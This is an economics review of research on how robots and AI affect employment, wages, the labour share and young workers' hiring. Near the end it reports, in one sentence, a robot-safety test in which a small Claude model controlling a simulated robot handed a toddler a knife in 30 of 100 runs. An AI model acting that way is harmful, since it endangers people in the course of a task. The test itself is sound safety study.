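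The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Jaravel and colleagues looked at automation technologies in general. Their measure of equipment includes some ordinary machinery, which raises employment in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

Jaravel and colleagues found a significant gain in industry employment only where firms faced international competition. If a French factory takes customers from an Italian one, the jobs lost in Italy don't appear in French data, so France's gain would be weak evidence of a gain across Europe as a whole.

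Bonfiglioli and coauthors, who also studied French firms, warned that robots may not be the reason that firms adopting them hire more workers, since a large number of orders can lead a firm both to adopt robots and to hire. The Spanish estimates have the same problem, because matching firms on their past can't remove differences in the orders they expect. An earlier study by Aghion and coauthors compared French regions and found that robots reduced employment.

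### The same workers before and after

A firm can grow while some of its employees lose out. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch firms' imports of robots between 2009 and 2020 to the pay and hours of their employees. Adopters raised output by about 15% and total hours by about 4%. Hours at competitors without robots again fell, by 6% for each standard deviation increase in adoption by rivals.

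At adopting firms, hourly wages fell by about 5.4% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.4% for everyone else. These figures compare groups whose members may differ in ways unrelated to robots. When the team compared each worker's pay with what that worker earned earlier, the gain for other employees shrank to 1.5%. The loss for routine workers shrank to 0.8%, with a standard error just as large.

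Acemoglu and colleagues say that differences between workers explain about half of the original effects, but most of the loss for routine workers. A gap remains within firms, where routine workers' wages fell by 2.3% relative to their colleagues' after adoption. Much of the raw difference existed before adoption, because firms that would later buy robots already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs that robots can't do.

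Existing employees also worked about 2% fewer hours after adoption, though total hours at these firms rose, so new hires must have made up the difference. The team found no significant effect on whether existing employees kept a job, and suggests that strict Dutch rules on dismissal may be one reason. In Germany, too, existing factory workers mostly kept their jobs.

The study's measure of robot adoption is rough. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has imported robots worth more than about €2,500 in total, which is far less than a typical installation costs. It doesn't count a firm that buys its robots from a dealer in the Netherlands. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms qualified, so a few large employers could strongly influence the results.

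### The average of 644 estimates

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, pooled 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies. Some of these studies measured robots per worker and others spending on robots, and some looked at jobs and others at hours. To put them on one scale, the team converted each estimate into a partial correlation,

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}}$$

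where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and $df$ is roughly the number of observations. The result lies between −1 and 1. The average was −0.02, and it came even closer to zero when the team corrected for the tendency of journals to prefer some results over others. For wages, 195 estimates averaged −0.03, with signs that researchers had published too many negative ones. A separate review of 52 studies, which its authors described in Asia Times, also put the average effect on wages close to zero.

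An average partial correlation measures how closely robots and jobs move together, not how many jobs robots create or destroy. It also shrinks as samples grow. An estimate four times its standard error gives a correlation of 0.15 in a study of 700 regions, but only 0.005 in a study of 720,000 workers. The German careers data are about as large as the larger of these, so even a big effect on those workers would give a correlation close to zero.

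The average also combines effects that should differ. Gains at Spanish firms that adopt robots offset losses at their rivals, and German gains in services offset losses in factories, although different people experience the gains and the losses. In the published version, *Robots vs. Workers* (2025), Guarascio and colleagues stress that effects are worse in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled jobs.

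Ordinary regressions also gave more favourable estimates for employment than those that used an instrument, by about 0.08 on the same scale. This would be expected if growing firms and industries buy more robots, and it suggests that the true average is somewhat lower than −0.02. However, Guarascio and colleagues didn't find that studies of firms were systematically more positive than studies of industries or regions once they allowed for other differences, so firms taking business from rivals can't explain all of the disagreement.

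Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, suggest that robots have a more favourable effect on employment in poorer countries, because higher wages in richer countries give firms a stronger reason to replace workers. The pooled estimates only partly fit this explanation, since those for the United States are the lowest but the most favourable are for rich countries outside the United States and the EU.

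## New tasks, and what the robot studies imply for AI

Nobody counts the new kinds of work that technology creates the way economists count robots. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated both automation and the creation of new tasks from the accounts of American industries. In their view, new tasks are the main reason that workers' share of income held up through earlier waves of automation. If they are right, the effect of AI on workers would depend heavily on whether such tasks keep appearing.

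### Why automation lowers the labour share

An industry's total pay equals its value added multiplied by its labour share. Automation raises value added by cutting costs, but it also moves tasks from workers to machines, which changes the labour share $s_L$:

$$s_L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\dfrac{r}{w}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

Here Γ is the share of tasks that workers do, $w$ is the wage and $r$ the cost of capital (both adjusted for productivity), and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When machines take over a task, Γ falls, and at given wages and capital costs the labour share falls too, whatever the value of σ. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise Γ and so always raise the labour share.

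If σ is 1, the labour share equals Γ. Suppose workers do 65% of an industry's tasks and machines take over another five percentage points, so the labour share drops to 60%. Total pay still rises by 1.5% if the savings raise value added by 10%, but it falls by 5% if they raise it by only 3%. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people without saving much.

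In American agriculture, the labour share fell from 33% to 17% after 1850 as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced farmhands. Over the same period, new factory and clerical jobs raised the labour share in industry from 47% to 55%, and total demand for labour grew.

### Inferring tasks from industry accounts

To measure the two effects since 1947, Acemoglu and Restrepo started with the change in each industry's labour share. They estimated how much of it came from changes in wages relative to the cost of capital, setting σ at 0.8, a value from earlier research. They attributed the rest to changes in who does the tasks, counting it as displacement in five-year windows where it was negative and as reinstatement where it was positive.

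| Yearly contribution to US labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth of total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the table leaves out two small effects.)

In the four decades before 1987, new tasks made up for almost all the work that automation took away. After 1987, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks created work for them more slowly. Over thirty years, the difference lowered labour demand by about 10%. In manufacturing, displacement alone lowered it by about 30%.

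Weaker productivity growth contributed more to the slowdown in pay growth, accounting for 0.86 of the 1.17 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the two problems have a common cause, because new tasks also raise productivity, while so-so automation barely raises it.

The main weakness is that Acemoglu and Restrepo never observed a new task. They measure reinstatement as the rise in the labour share left over after allowing for wages and capital costs, and other things can affect that remainder. If firms gain the power to charge customers more or pay workers less, profits rise and the labour share falls, so the method may record displacement even though no machine has taken over any work. They acknowledge this problem and leave it for later research. When an industry automates and creates new work within the same five years, the method also captures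 only the difference between the two effects, so the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement could be too low.

They checked the remainder against other data for 1987–2017. It was more negative in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and more positive in industries with more new job titles and occupations. The remainder therefore probably contains information about tasks, but these checks do not confirm that reinstatement added 0.35% a year.

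### The case for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo thought incentives had tilted innovation towards automation, partly because the US tax code subsidizes equipment and taxes employment. In 2023 Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson extended this argument to AI in a CEPR Policy Insight. Their *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) divides technologies into five types and illustrates four with an electrician's work.

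| Type | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and ethernet, which need new skills | Rises | Rises |
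| Expertise-levelling | Device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do, and only the fourth type is sure to qualify. Even new tasks may not help the workers machines displaced. Much of the new work for Americans without a college education was skilled factory and office work before 1980, but new work then shifted towards professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree.

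Firms may automate too much when some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a profitable product depends on what they know. Replacing these workers shifts money from pay to profits, so a manager may automate their jobs even if the firm as a whole becomes less productive. Developers then build what such managers buy, and many developers also treat machines that surpass people at everything as the goal of their field. Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies in response, including a more even tax treatment of equipment and labour, stronger competition policy and public investment in AI for health care and education.

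Their evidence that firms neglect pro-worker tools is anecdotal, as they admit. The best-documented of their five examples is an app on a Chinese delivery platform that converts speech to text and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments can phone customers. These couriers had received more bad reviews than others, and the app closed the gap. But other couriers already phoned customers, so under the paper's own definitions the app looks more like an example of levelling than of a new task.

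Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the definition. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads expertise tends to lower its price. Education does the same. Literate people once earned a premium, which disappeared when schools taught everyone to read and write, but nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues call levelling technologies ambiguous rather than harmful, and their example of ride-hailing apps shows why. The number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average. Incumbent drivers lost income while many other people found work, so calling such a technology "pro-worker" means implicitly choosing whose gains to count.

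Gans also argues, more damagingly, that economists should first identify a market failure, as they did with pollution, and that the nine policies have no obvious connection to one. The argument about well-paid workers does identify a market failure, and tax reform might reduce it, but it's hard to see how looser occupational licensing or more AI expertise in government would.

### The robot method applied to AI

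Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, came closest to repeating the American robot study for AI. They compared the same 722 commuting zones over two decades, 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. Since no official statistics on AI use existed, they counted the people who build and run AI.

In a February 2024 draft, Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe how they chose the occupations they use to measure AI adoption. They started with a list of software that American employers ask for in job advertisements and picked 54 programs used for machine learning or for handling large datasets. They then found 19 occupations that required at least two of these programs and drew on degrees in computing, mathematics or operations research. They measure a zone's AI adoption as the growth of employment in these occupations over a decade, divided by the zone's total employment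 in 2000.

A local boom could raise both AI hiring and employment in general, so they used an instrument much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's exposure measure:

$$\text{AI exposure}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{188} \ell_{ci}\,\frac{H_{i,\text{end}}-H_{i,\text{start}}}{L_{i,2000}}$$

$H$ is the number of AI workers in an industry nationwide at the start and end of the decade, $L$ is the industry's total number of workers, and $\ell_{ci}$ is the industry's share of the zone's employment in 1980. The measure uses 188 industries, so it is much more detailed than the robot data, which have 19.

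*AI adoption and jobs*, Economic Policy's summary of a study it published, reports that employment fell relative to population in zones with higher AI adoption, even after controlling for robots and Chinese imports. It estimates that AI lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points, compared with a hypothetical zone that adopted no AI. For robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate implies a loss of about 0.4 points in a zone with average exposure between 1990 and 2007. The AI losses were larger in services than in manufacturing. Only jobs in the top tenth of the pay scale and those that require a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics gained.

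The instrument for AI is weaker than the one for robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robot adoption to remove purely American causes, whereas Bonfiglioli and colleagues used growth in AI occupations within the United States. If a change in regulation, for example, led an American industry to hire programmers and shed other staff, the estimate would wrongly attribute the job losses to AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues ran several checks for such shocks and concluded that these were unlikely to drive the result.

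It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to AI, because the 19 occupations include web developers, network administrators and computer support staff. Counting only data scientists gave similar results, which is reassuring. But the draft puts all 19 occupations together at just over 0.2% of US employment in 2020. That seems too low for a list that includes every software developer, since data scientists alone numbered 246,000 in 2024, or about 0.15% of employment. Until someone explains the figure, there's little point in working out how many jobs were lost per AI worker.

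Generative AI played almost no part in these results. The last surveys date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the AI of that time mostly ranked search results, recommended products and targeted advertising.

### Services, speed and cost

In Germany, new jobs in business services made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, but AI can do much of the office work in those services. The AI company Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% of those in office and administrative ones. Actual use was far lower, with Anthropic's own model, Claude, covering only 33% of the computing tasks at the time. If use catches up, displaced office workers may have to look for physical or personal work, the reverse of the shift in Germany.

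They may also have less time to do it. German factories lost jobs to robots gradually over twenty years, but AI capabilities change much faster. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model could not operate a robot dog on its own. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a newer model worked about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on every task the teams had completed. Jobs won't change at that speed, because firms take longer to reorganize their work than developers take to release a model, but firms also don't have to rebuild a factory first.

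Robots themselves remain expensive. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in the American economy, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The index defines robots more broadly than the robot studies do, including any autonomous machine that senses and acts, such as a self-driving vehicle. It also describes work that people still do. Robots presumably long ago took over many of the tasks where they were cheapest, which would help explain why the share is so small even though factories have five million robots.

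*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, uses welding as an example. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the worker. Even if robots became another 20% cheaper, they would be competitive on cost for only 0.8% of working time.

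The 40-year forecast is very sensitive to its assumption that prices fall by about 3% a year. The quality-adjusted prices that Graetz and Michaels used fell by about 11% a year. At that rate, the same price cut would take about 11 years.

Better software could speed things up too, because general-purpose AI models can now control robots they were not built for, although they still make serious mistakes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

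The difference in cost affects demand for labour as well as the speed of adoption. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, larger savings create more demand for labour, so software that did a task for a tenth of a worker's pay could leave total demand higher than robots did, even if it displaced more workers. This wouldn't help displaced workers whose skills had lost their value.

### Young workers and AI

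German factories adjusted to robots mainly by hiring fewer young people, and the French evidence on AI looks similar. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

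The Canadian result is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so a weak economy also hurts young people first. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs controls for a general slump, but not for one that happens to hit exposed industries harder. The AI studies also cover less than four years since ChatGPT appeared, while the German study used twenty years of data and an instrument for robot adoption.

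If AI is the cause, young people may find it harder to adapt than they did to robots in Germany, where they turned to service jobs and degrees. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are the office and computing jobs that people study for.

Anthropic, which uses AI heavily, is one example of a company where displacement and new tasks are occurring together. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026 these agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees now spend time monitoring the agents and building tools to keep track of them, which is the kind of new work Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. But hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy, which beginners have had little chance to show.
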